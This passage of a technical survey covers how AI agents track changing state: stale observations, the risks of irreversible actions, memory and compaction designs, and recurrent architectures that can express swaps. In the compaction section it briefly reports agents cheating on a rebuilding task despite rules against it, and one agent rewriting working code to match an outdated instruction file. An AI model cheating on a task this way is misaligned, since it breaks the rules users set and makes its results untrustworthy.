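Even a perfect observation describes the environment only at the moment the agent made it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) measured what happens when a file changes after an agent has read it. The researchers built 40 question-answering tasks from a set of documents and altered a fact that the answer depended on. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original. This left the correct answer in the file and the false one in the agent's context.

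The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly. In the second condition, the agent received an alert that the file had changed. In the third, it could not answer until it had looked at the changes. In the last, a system called Concord tracked which file each observation came from and corrected or removed the old text in the agent's context.

| Model | No help | Alert | Forced check | Concord |
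|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models answered every question correctly when the files did not change, so the failures came from the outdated observation. An alert fixed only some of them. Even after the forced check, with both the old and new text in the context, the models sometimes gave the old answer. Concord's perfect score depended on the test making every change through a channel that Concord was watching. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) takes a similar approach for office documents. Its harness computes a fingerprint of each file after every batch of edits and labels earlier readings as stale if the fingerprint has changed. In both designs, ordinary software detects the change, so detection doesn't depend on the model.

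Often no software monitors the environment for changes, so the agent has to judge from the time elapsed whether to check again. A share price from an hour ago is probably wrong, while a published specification is probably still right. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should reuse an earlier result or call the tool again after various delays, then measured how well the choices of 18 models agreed with their judgements. Random choices would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with timestamps.

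The timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning traces mentioned a timestamp. The models also called tools more in longer conversations, so they may have been using the number of turns as a substitute for elapsed time. Training several small open models on such examples produced large gains, which suggests that models can learn the skill.

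Agents can also ignore visible signs of change. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) gave models 227 tasks in which the environment changes partway through and makes the original plan fail. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4%. A dominant failure was to continue with the old plan, repeating the same tool calls with similar arguments instead of checking the state first. Agents also often stopped after a successful call without verifying that the result met the new requirements. The low scores reflect both stale information and the difficulty of replanning, so they don't show how often agents missed the change.

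Outdated text can override a current observation. Coding agents read project instructions from files that people often forget to update. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, but a file describing it as version 18 stayed in use for 13 days. The harness presents such files to the model as instructions, but the model sees the code as tool output, which models learn to treat only as information. In the paper's experiment, one agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file.

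### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that restarts the wrong server can look again and restart the right one, but looking again won't recover a disk it erased by mistake. Before an irreversible action, the agent must check the current state, and that state must stay the same until the agent acts.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the computer security term "time-of-check to time-of-use" to this problem. An agent checks a state in one step and relies on it in a later one, and an attacker or another process can change the state in between. Language models lengthen the gap because they must process the observation before choosing an action. For agents that use a web browser, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) puts the delay at seconds or more, during which the page can change. Browsers do not let an agent check the page and act on it in one indivisible step.

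Other tools can offer such a step. Suppose the agent wants to erase server 2 because it believes that the server runs only the cache. Instead of listing the services and then erasing the server, it could send a single command that erases server 2 only if it is running the cache, and that blocks any swap until the command finishes. If another agent has moved the web service there in the meantime, the command fails and the data survive. The agent still has to state the right condition, but it no longer depends on an observation that may be a few seconds old.

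### The price of looking again

Checking more often reduces the risk of acting on old information, but every check has a cost. In Liu and colleagues' test, forcing agents to look at the changes before answering raised their token use by 60–80%. (Concord used fewer tokens than no help at all.)

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured both the benefit and the harm of observing the environment again. They ran Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, on text-based household tasks. On 75 test tasks, the model succeeded 81% of the time with current observations, but only 60% when one observation was replaced with the one from two actions earlier.

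In a separate group of 93 tasks, all of which the model could complete undisturbed, an unnecessary extra look lowered the success rate by 6.45 percentage points. This choice of tasks exaggerates the harm, because it left no failures for an extra look to fix. In two wider groups that included failures, the average effects were −3.8 points, which may be due to chance, and zero. The outcome of an extra look also depended only partly on what the agent saw. When the model had outdated observations, a full look rescued ten tasks, and a look whose result Xiao and colleagues hid from the model rescued eight of the same ten.

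Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to predict when observing the environment again would help. It intervened in 16% of runs, never when the observation was current. This raised overall success from 70.3% to 73.3%, recovering less than half of the loss caused by the older observation.

The less reliably an agent tracks state, the more often it needs to check the environment. With the error rates fitted to GPT-4o in *The Deterministic Horizon*, an agent would have to check about every two steps to keep a 95% chance of having the right state. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps could go 51 steps between checks. If each check is a test suite that takes 20 minutes, a job with 1,000 changes would need about a week of testing in the first case and less than seven hours in the second.

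## Notes, summaries and structured memory

An agent cannot look up everything it needs in its environment, and on a long job its own history eventually outgrows the context window. It then has to work from a shorter memory, which changes with each event much as the state does:

mₜ = U(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here mₜ is the memory after t events, oₜ is the latest event, and U is the update method. The memory is good enough if it supports the same answers to all later questions as the full history would. The table lists four common designs.

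| Memory | What happens when new events arrive | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A model condenses the old summary and the new events | The model leaves out something it needs later, or restates a guess as a fact |
| Retrieval | Software adds the events to an archive and fetches some of them later | The search returns events that later ones have cancelled |
| Ledger | A model rewrites a list of current facts | The model deletes an entry or applies an update wrongly |
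| Rule-based record | A program applies each event to fixed fields | The events reach the program in garbled form, or the record lacks a field that matters |

A summary of the server-swap log works if it gives the current arrangement, but not if it records only that several services moved. A search for "server 5" finds entry 3, which doesn't identify the web service. A ledger works as long as the model applies every swap correctly. A program applies the swaps without mistakes, but its author must know in advance to track the arrangement.

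### A log of grants and withdrawals

In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, Tianhao Guo and Chongyao Guo compare these designs on a single task. A model reads the access policy and a log of events that grant, withdraw or reconfirm services' permission to write to resources, then must approve or deny a request. The security office outranks access administration, which outranks the operations console, and a lower office can't overturn a higher office's decision while that decision is in force. Grants may expire, services can gain access through groups, and some resources accept writes only during an open change window.

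Each event either sets an entry to a fixed value or has no effect, so the task only requires tracking the last value written to each entry. If models fail at it, the theoretical barrier to tracking swaps cannot be the reason.

The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order of the decisive events or in one field. In one log, a service receives a grant, then a withdrawal, then a reconfirmation, so the model should approve. In the other log in the pair, the withdrawal comes last, so the model should deny. A model that counts grants, or that reacts to any alarming word, will get one log of each pair wrong. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on approvals and on denials, so guessing scores 50%.

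Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored 72–86% after 8 or 16 events, but 48–55% after 256. They were especially bad at recognizing restored access. After 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused 11 of 19 requests that a reconfirmation should have allowed. When Guo and Guo replaced the 256-event log with a list of current permissions, the same model scored 85%, compared with 67% when it had both the list and the log.

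Unrelated lines seem to cause most of the decline in performance. Raising the number of events about the relevant service and resource from 3 to 17 had no clear effect, but more events about other services, or a longer log, made the models noticeably worse at telling approvals from denials.

### A horizon that depends on the reader

Stronger models can read longer logs. Guo and Guo define a model's operational horizon as the shortest tested log at which an explicit record of the state beats reading the log by at least ten percentage points, with a confidence interval above zero. Unlike horizon length, this measure compares two ways of giving the same model information.

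For gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the operational horizon is about 1,024 events. The model scored 95% when reading logs of 256 events, 92% at 512 and 87% at 1,024, compared with 99% when using the record at 1,024. In a second run at that length, the record led by nine points instead of twelve, so the estimate is right at the threshold. The gap was much larger on a different kind of log, about export shipments, where the model's accuracy fell from 98% at 256 events to 72% at 1,024 but was still 100% with the record.

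On the access logs, the score of QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 85% at 256 events to 52% at 1,024, partly because 25 of its 200 attempts ended without a decision.

Guo and Guo state that none of their theorems limits a reader that sees the whole log in order, since replaying the log always gives the right answer. The horizon is an empirical result for particular models, prompts and token budgets. The tests didn't include the leading models of late 2026, which may well have longer horizons.

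### Why relevance is not enough

Many retrieval systems choose old passages by how well they match the question, without considering when the events happened. Guo and Guo prove a limit on such systems that applies no matter how capable the model reading the passages is.

Suppose a log records that a service called heron was granted write permission, then had it withdrawn, then had it restored. Heron may now write, but it could not if the last two events were swapped. Now suppose the log continues with alternating withdrawals and restorations until it contains m events about heron, ending with a restoration. A second log is identical except that its last two events are swapped.

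A memory keeps b of these events with their time stamps, but ignores order when choosing them. If the memory keeps neither of the final two events, the model receives the same lines for both logs, so it must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one.

After the initial grant, there are (m − 1)/2 withdrawals and equally many restorations. The selection can't distinguish the last withdrawal from earlier ones, so every withdrawal has the same chance of being kept. The same is true of the restorations. The chance of keeping at least one of the final two events is therefore at most 2b/(m − 1), which gives

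error ≥ ½ × (1 − 2b/(m − 1)) = ½ − b/(m − 1)

With three events, one line can be enough, because the withdrawal's time stamp shows whether it came second or last. With 65 events and two lines, the error is at least 47%. As the history grows and the number of lines stays fixed, the minimum error approaches 50%. Sorting the retrieved lines by time can't fix this, because the decisive ones are usually missing. The proof holds for any access policy, as long as two updates whose order changes the answer are hidden among others that look just like them.

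Keeping the latest lines about heron works here but fails when offices have different ranks. If the security office withdraws access and the operations console then issues several grants, the latest lines are all grants that have no effect. In the experiments, this kind of memory was wrong half the time once such grants had filled it. Keeping the last event that took effect is always enough in this example, but identifying that event requires applying the policy as events arrive.

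### Models read events better than they apply them

Guo and Guo prompted Qwen2.5-14B to keep a ledger of current permissions in at most 256 tokens and to rewrite it every 16 events. Answers from the ledger were 66% accurate after 32 events and 50% after 256, which is no better than guessing. The final ledgers averaged 171 tokens, so the model had room for more entries. But only 8 of the 80 mentioned the service and resource in the question, because the model had removed entries it treated as inactive.

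Yet when the same model saw one line at a time, it correctly converted 35,743 of 35,744 lines into structured events. A program then applied these events according to the policy, and the model answered from the resulting record. The table compares this approach with the alternatives after 256 events. Phi-4 is a Microsoft model of about the same size.

| What the model answers from | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
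|---|---|---|
| Its own ledger | 50% | 60% |
| A store of facts that it edits | 59% | 54% |
| A table that it updates from the structured events | 59% | 58% |
| Lines found by keyword search | 59% | 66% |
| The full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 64% | 73% |
| A record that a program updates from the structured events | 80% | 84% |
| The lines that the answer depends on, selected by a hand-written rule | 78% | 89% |

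Qwen2.5-32B reached 89% accuracy when a program kept the record. The most informative comparison is with the table that the model updated itself, because both methods started from the same structured events. Moving the updates from the model to a program raised accuracy by 21 to 26 points. Lee's experiment with rearrangements of five items divided the work in the same way.

The record implied the right answer 98% of the time. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model read the record. QwQ-32B, a better reader, scored 98% from the same kind of record.

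How long a reading mistake lasts depends on what the model misread. If all offices have equal rank, the next event about the same service and resource overwrites the mistake. But if the model attributes a console grant to the security office, the program will reject later decisions from lower-ranked offices. In one simulation, the simulated reader missed 10% of events, reversed 5% of decisions and got 6% of ranks wrong. When a security-office event was decisive, the error rate was 24% with two later events that had no effect and 70% with 32.

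The last method in the table keeps the whole log uncompressed. When a question arrives, it fetches every line that names both the service and the resource, along with the lines about the service's groups, the resource's group permissions and its change window. It fetches about three lines per question. It matched the program's record at 256 events, although phi-4 scored only 61% with it on logs of 64 events. Guo and Guo conclude that the decisive factor is selecting what the answer depends on, whether the memory does this when it stores an event or when it receives a question.

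Software can find the relevant lines in the access log by name. That wouldn't work for the server puzzle, because whether a swap affects the web service depends on where the service was at the time. To find the relevant entries, the software would already have to track the state.

### Compaction in working agents

Most coding agent harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, rely on compaction, usually by having a model summarise the history. Coding agents usually have no program that updates a record of the whole job. Tests of compaction suggest very different levels of harm to the agent.

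For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, it completed 68.5%.

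Stopping later had opposite effects in web search and coding. For coding, Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that kept the edited files but received neither the history nor a summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

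A coding agent's progress accumulates in the repository, where it survives compaction. A search agent's evidence exists mostly in the context, so compaction can lose more of it as the search goes on. When summaries left something out, agents often repeated work until they ran out of actions. They tended to stop too early when summaries presented tentative evidence as settled.

These figures probably overstate the damage in ordinary use. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, which left no room to recover lost information. The coding histories also averaged 8,800 tokens, far too short to need compaction in practice.

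*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. At the lower threshold, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. However, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult later did not improve results.

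Summaries can lose instructions even while scores stay stable. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness prompted for constraints that should persist. Once a rule was missing, later summaries had no source to restore it from. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions don't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

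Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for features, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a missing feature requirement from the code it has written, but not that the user told it to leave the database alone.

Some newer designs keep part of the context word for word. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to compact and leaves the original task unchanged, which would protect rules stated at the start but not those a user adds later. *CliffCompaction* (2026) keeps the user's instructions and the model's own text in full for two context windows, then discards them. It argues against summaries on the grounds that a mostly correct one gives the model no reason to reread the files and discover what is missing.

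### Memories that go out of date

An agent may also carry notes from one job to the next. If it only adds notes, old ones stay in memory after they stop being true. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when the tool for a task stops working and another replaces it. The simulated agent succeeded 30.9% of the time without memory and 21.0% with an append-only memory, which kept pointing to the old tool. With TEPA, which withdraws a record when recent attempts contradict it, success rose to 95.0%.

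A memory that replaced each old success with the latest one also scored 21.0%. The agent kept trying the old tool, which kept failing, so it never recorded a success with the new tool.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which a memory does more harm than good. Suppose it presents an outdated record with probability ξ, and the agent follows that record with probability η. If b is the gain in success rate from the records that are still correct, memory lowers performance overall when

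ξη > b

If the agent sees an outdated note in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, the correct notes must raise its success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make up for this.

The tool experiment used a fixed program as the agent, so it shows how harm can come from bad records but not how often a language model would follow them. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, append-only memory scored 58.3%, while TEPA and simple replacement both scored 89.0%. The new facts in that test were stated outright, so replacing the old value was enough. The test had no condition without memory. When questions required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4%.

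Companies have started to let models revise memories in the background. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to become outdated and eventually wrong. Its new system, called dreaming, revises them as time passes. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* gives the example of "going to Singapore in July", which becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews an agent's past sessions and memories and extracts patterns from them.

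Frequent rewriting can also make a memory less useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 33 tasks that it could solve without memory in at least one of ten runs. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of building and condensing a memory, and 38.5% after ten rounds. Choosing tasks that the model could already solve favours having no memory. But agents based on GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which managed their own memories, improved at first and then fell back to their original level or below it.

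Research has concentrated more on finding memories than on correcting them. Of the 435 works that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified in *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieval, 127 with updating, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. Correcting the record is often not enough, because summaries and learned procedures based on it may remain in use. For example, an agent that corrects the location of the web service may still have a saved restart procedure that names the old server.

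### Deciding what the state consists of

An explicit record greatly reduces the number of tokens a model needs for each decision on a long job. At 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b used about 28,000 tokens to answer from the access log and 1,300 to answer from the record. The size of the record depends on how many permissions it tracks, not on the length of the log. But building the record takes one model call per event, so the total saving depends on how many decisions use it.

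The record must also contain facts that the model is never asked about. Recording whether one service may access one resource takes one bit. But the rank of the office behind the current decision determines which later events can change it, so even without expiry dates, groups or change windows, the record has to distinguish six situations, which takes about 2.6 bits. A model that records only whether access is currently allowed can answer correctly now, but it can't tell which later events should change the answer.

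In the access-log experiments, people had already worked out which facts to record and how to update them. Guo and Guo tested whether a model could do this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the policy and the event format and asking it to write the update program. The program's answers differed from the benchmark's in 257 of 2,000 histories, all because the event format didn't specify what a reconfirmation does to withdrawn access. With that one choice corrected, every answer matched. Even after the same clarification, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's best program was no better than guessing on cases that depended on rank.

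So a strong model can write the update rules if it has a complete policy. An agent repairing a large program or working for a user rarely has one, so it must decide what to record before it knows what will matter. If its record of the servers has no place for planned shutdowns, the record will omit a user's passing remark that server 5 will be switched off on Friday, even if the agent tracks every swap accurately.

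## Architectures that carry state from step to step

Written reasoning, tools and memory compensate for a transformer's lack of an internal state that it updates from one token to the next. Other architectures have such a state. Mozer and colleagues argue that it would suit routine updates better than written reasoning, because people can follow a novel without constantly reminding themselves how two characters are related. The state can also be small. According to *LEAPS*, a model that does the benchmark's state-tracking tasks efficiently needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input.

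### Recurrence over depth and over steps

A network is recurrent if it feeds the result of a computation back into the same computation. Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by whether this feedback runs over the network's depth, the steps of the input, or both, and by how many input tokens the network processes per recurrent step.

A looped transformer is recurrent over depth because it runs all the tokens through the same layers several times. Looping 30 layers ten times gives an effective depth of 300 layers. This raises the depth limit but doesn't remove it, because the arrangement of the servers still moves to a higher layer with each log entry. In theory, though, the number of layers needed for the server puzzle grows only logarithmically with the length of the log, so a few extra loops could cover much longer logs.

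Recurrence over steps passes the state from earlier tokens to later ones. If a deep layer can send the current state to a shallow layer that processes the next token, the number of layers doesn't limit how many times the model can update the state. The table compares some of the designs in the taxonomy.

| Design | Where the state goes | Does depth limit tracking? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | Through the same layers again | Yes | All tokens in parallel |
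| Linear recurrence, such as Mamba or DeltaNet | To the next token, within one layer | Depends on the update rule | All tokens in parallel |
| Block-recurrent transformer | To the next block of tokens | Only within a block | One block at a time |
| Feedback transformer | From deep layers to shallow layers at the next token | No | One token at a time |

The last column matters because language models learn from trillions of tokens. A transformer can train on every token of a text at once, since the text already supplies all the inputs. With 32 layers and a text of 8,192 tokens, this takes 32 layer computations in sequence. A feedback transformer of the same depth has to finish each token before it starts the next, which takes 8,192 × 32, or 262,144, and would leave most of the hardware idle most of the time. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining a model without recurrence and adding recurrence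 later, or passing the state on only once per sentence.

They also argue that tracking a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule requires this kind of sequential training. Linear recurrences can avoid it because their update rule is restricted to multiplying the state by a matrix. The product of two of these matrices is a matrix of the same size, so a computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. For 8,192 updates this takes 13 rounds per layer. The same method shows that the server puzzle is in NC1.

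### How Gated DeltaNet swaps two values

Mamba can be trained in parallel but cannot express swaps, because its matrices are diagonal. Gated DeltaNet, a newer linear recurrence, has a richer update. In the notation of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, it is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The state S is a table of numbers that stores values under keys. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. At each token, the layer computes a key k of length 1, a value v, a gate α between 0 and 1 that scales the whole table, and a write strength β. If α and β are both 1, the update erases whatever the table held under k and writes v there. For example, it could replace a stored timeout with a new value of 90 seconds from a log. To read the table, the layer multiplies it by a query.

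For the server puzzle, S could have one row per server, with each row holding a code for a service. To swap servers 1 and 2, the layer sets v to zero, α to 1 and k to (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, work out what then happens to the first two rows:

β = 1: I − kkᵀ = ½ (1 1; 1 1)

β = 2: I − 2kkᵀ = (0 1; 1 0)

(The semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.) With β = 1, both rows become the average of the old ones, which erases the information about which server ran the web service. With β = 2, the rows swap.

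An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line. Here, the eigenvalue 1 − β multiplies the difference between the two rows. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, so an update can preserve the difference or shrink it. Letting β go up to 2 allows an eigenvalue of −1, which reverses the difference, swapping the rows. Any rearrangement can be made from swaps, and any group of reversible updates to a finite system works like a set of rearrangements. The other updates can be built from overwrites, which need only β = 1. By Krohn and Rhodes's theorem, a stack of layers that can perform both swaps and overwrites can track any system with finitely many states, even when each number is stored in a fixed number of bits.

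A rearrangement of five items takes up to four swaps. If one token represents the whole rearrangement, the network needs more layers or a variant called DeltaProduct, which applies several updates per token.

In exact arithmetic, Gated DeltaNet cannot track even a toggle without negative eigenvalues, but rounding can make a toggle possible without them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which every product is rounded to a multiple of 1/25, and repeatedly applying the same matrix switches the state between (9, 8)/25 and (10, 7)/25. Without rounding, applying that matrix a second time would change nothing. It isn't known how far up the four levels a model can get by using rounding this way.

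### Training on StateBench

The same paper tested what networks learn in practice by training models with 275 million parameters directly on StateBench problems. The training problems had 8 to 256 updates, and the test problems had up to 64,000.

| Architecture | Three easier levels | General finite level |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position encoding | Learns r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but accuracy drops just beyond the training lengths | Does not fully learn even the training lengths |
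| Transformer with rotary position encoding | The same, but accuracy holds to roughly ten times the training lengths | Does not fully learn even the training lengths |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Generalises perfectly | Learns the training lengths, but accuracy drops just beyond them |
| Gated DeltaNet, with negative eigenvalues | Generalises perfectly | Accuracy holds to roughly ten times the training lengths |

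Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like their recurrent layers. They were nearly perfect on the three easier levels, and on the hardest level those with negative eigenvalues generalised further than those without.

Ten times the training length is about 2,500 updates. This is within the range where the much larger frontier models did no better than chance, although the small models had trained only on StateBench. It is also far short of what is possible in theory, where Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues could track swaps in a sequence of any length.

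StateBench supplies the final state of each training sequence, whereas ordinary code only occasionally shows what its variables hold. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn from such partial information. They wrote rearrangements of five variables as Python sessions with occasional print statements that revealed part of the state. They trained 280-million-parameter models on sessions of up to 64 commands, with at most eight commands between print statements.

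DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task in all five training runs and stayed accurate on sequences of 128 commands with 16 commands between reveals. The version without negative eigenvalues and the transformer did not learn to track the state. Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, worked for simple swaps when reveals were frequent, but accuracy fell as reveals became rarer.

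Siems and colleagues also found where DeltaNet does the tracking. In one head of layer 12, β was consistently close to 2, the value that produces a swap. Accuracy dropped sharply when they scaled β down in that head to rule out negative eigenvalues, but doing the same to any other head made no difference. The network had evidently learned the method the theory describes.

### How much data each architecture needs

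A transformer might learn state tracking if it saw enough examples. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* measured how many are enough by training small models more than 200,000 times, mainly to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed modulus. This task belongs to the soluble level. The table shows the smallest training set that worked for sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers.

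| What the model learned to write | Six-layer transformer | LSTM, a classic recurrent network | Linear recurrence with unrestricted matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running total after each number | 2 million | 80 | 10 |
| All the running totals, after reading the whole list | 1,700 | 68,100 | Did not learn |

The recurrent networks needed very few examples when they could output the running total right after reading each number, but they did badly when they had to go back over the whole list from memory. The transformer did much better in that format because it could look up each number and its own previous total.

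Agents do much of their reasoning in this second way, which is a reason to prefer hybrids to purely recurrent models. A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long text. In Merrill and colleagues' configuration, a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 MiB regardless of input length, while a standard attention layer stores 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens.

To see why the transformer needed so much data, *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* trained a separate model for each sequence length and compared the total number of examples they needed with the number a single model needed to learn all the lengths. A model that reuses one update rule at every length should need far fewer examples than the separate models combined, and the recurrent networks did when they gave totals as they read. Transformers saved few or no examples. When they wrote the totals after reading,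 one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models together. The transformers had apparently learned a different solution for each length, and none of them worked on sequences twice as long as those in training. The researchers found the same pattern for rearrangements of five items.

These models are tiny and were not trained on ordinary text, so the numbers are weak evidence of how many examples a frontier model would need. But the results suggest why even pretraining on a huge amount of text may not produce a general method for tracking state.

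### Why tracking drifts

Even a recurrent network that has learned the right update applies it imprecisely, and small errors build up in its state. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that affine recurrent networks, a large class that includes Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, cannot correct these errors. In an affine network, each update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, and neither the matrix nor the vector depends on the current state.

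The core of the proof is short. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are the vectors that represent two arrangements of the servers, and consider a series of updates that leaves every arrangement as it was, such as the same swap twice. Together these updates form an affine map, F(h) = Ah + b. If the network tracks correctly, F returns c₁ to c₁ and c₂ to c₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

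So A has no effect along the direction that separates the two arrangements. If the state drifts from c₁ towards c₂ by δ, then F(c₁ + δ) = c₁ + δ, so the error remains. A matrix that shrank the error would also shrink the distance between the correct vectors, since both lie along the same direction.

If each step adds a small error in a consistent direction, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if two arrangements are 1 unit apart and each step adds 0.001, the state is halfway to the wrong arrangement after 500 steps. The theorem puts no upper limit on how long tracking can last, because this depends on how small training makes the errors. It also does not apply to a value such as the timeout, because overwriting the value erases its error too.

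Chung and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 updates and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest test length at which each type was still at least 90% accurate, based on the better of its one-layer and two-layer versions. Kimi Delta Attention is the recurrent layer of Kimi Linear, a hybrid language model.

| Network | Toggle | Counter from 0 to 5 | Order of three items |
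|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Affine network with gates set by the input | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Classic recurrent network with a tanh function | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The classic network passes its state through the tanh function, so its update is not affine. The slope of tanh depends on the state, which lets the network pull a slightly wrong vector back towards the nearest correct one. When Chung and colleagues added noise to the state at step 20, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. Rescaling the whole state after each update is also nonlinear, but it did not have this effect.

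For the affine networks, the researchers compared the spread of the vectors for one arrangement with the distance to the nearest other arrangement. The step at which the spread first exceeded half that distance strongly predicted how long a network would stay accurate (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales).

Drift of this kind could explain why Gated DeltaNet lost accuracy on StateBench's swaps after about ten times the training length, but the StateBench study did not measure drift. The two studies' results also partly conflict. Counters and three-item orderings belong to the soluble level, where StateBench's Gated DeltaNet models generalised perfectly, but Chung and colleagues' models stayed accurate on them for only 100 or 200 updates. The StateBench models were larger and trained on longer sequences, which may have made their errors much smaller. Rounding, which is not an affine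 operation, may also help by restoring a slightly wrong number to the correct value.

The obvious remedy is a state-dependent update, but this loses the exact pairwise combination of updates that makes affine networks fast to train. Chung and colleagues point to recent methods for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, and to hybrids that mix affine layers with attention or nonlinear layers.

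### Updates the model cannot fully see

An agent often can't tell exactly what an update did. Siems and colleagues show that linear recurrences have a separate problem with this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a script swaps the services on servers 2 and 3 with probability one half, and the agent then checks server 2 and finds its service unchanged. Server 3 must then be unchanged too. To reach that conclusion, the model has to discard the possibilities that the check ruled out and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

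The scaling divides by a number that depends on the state, which a linear update cannot do. The network can postpone the division until it reads the state, but in the meantime the number for server 3 halves each time the script runs, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. After about 25 runs it is too small for the standard 16-bit half-precision format and becomes zero. A full listing of what each server is running resets the numbers, so even an agent with a recurrent state would benefit from seeing one occasionally.

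### Recurrent layers in large language models

Several large language models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, already contain recurrent layers. According to Merrill and colleagues, neither uses the extension to negative eigenvalues. The decline of Qwen 3.5 35B on longer LEAPS inputs is therefore not evidence against recurrence that can express swaps.

Olmo Hybrid does have negative eigenvalues. The Allen Institute for AI built it to be closely comparable to the transformer Olmo 3 7B, but with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Before training it, Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve some problems that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. In one such problem, five variables each hold a position in a long list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the list item at the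 first variable's position. An agent faces the same kind of problem when it must work out which server now runs the web service and then find that server's address in a long inventory. Small hybrids trained on the list problem remained essentially perfect at 128 swaps, but without negative eigenvalues their accuracy was 57%.

The full-size hybrid model reached Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, the test of recall from long inputs, it scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long inputs. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9%.

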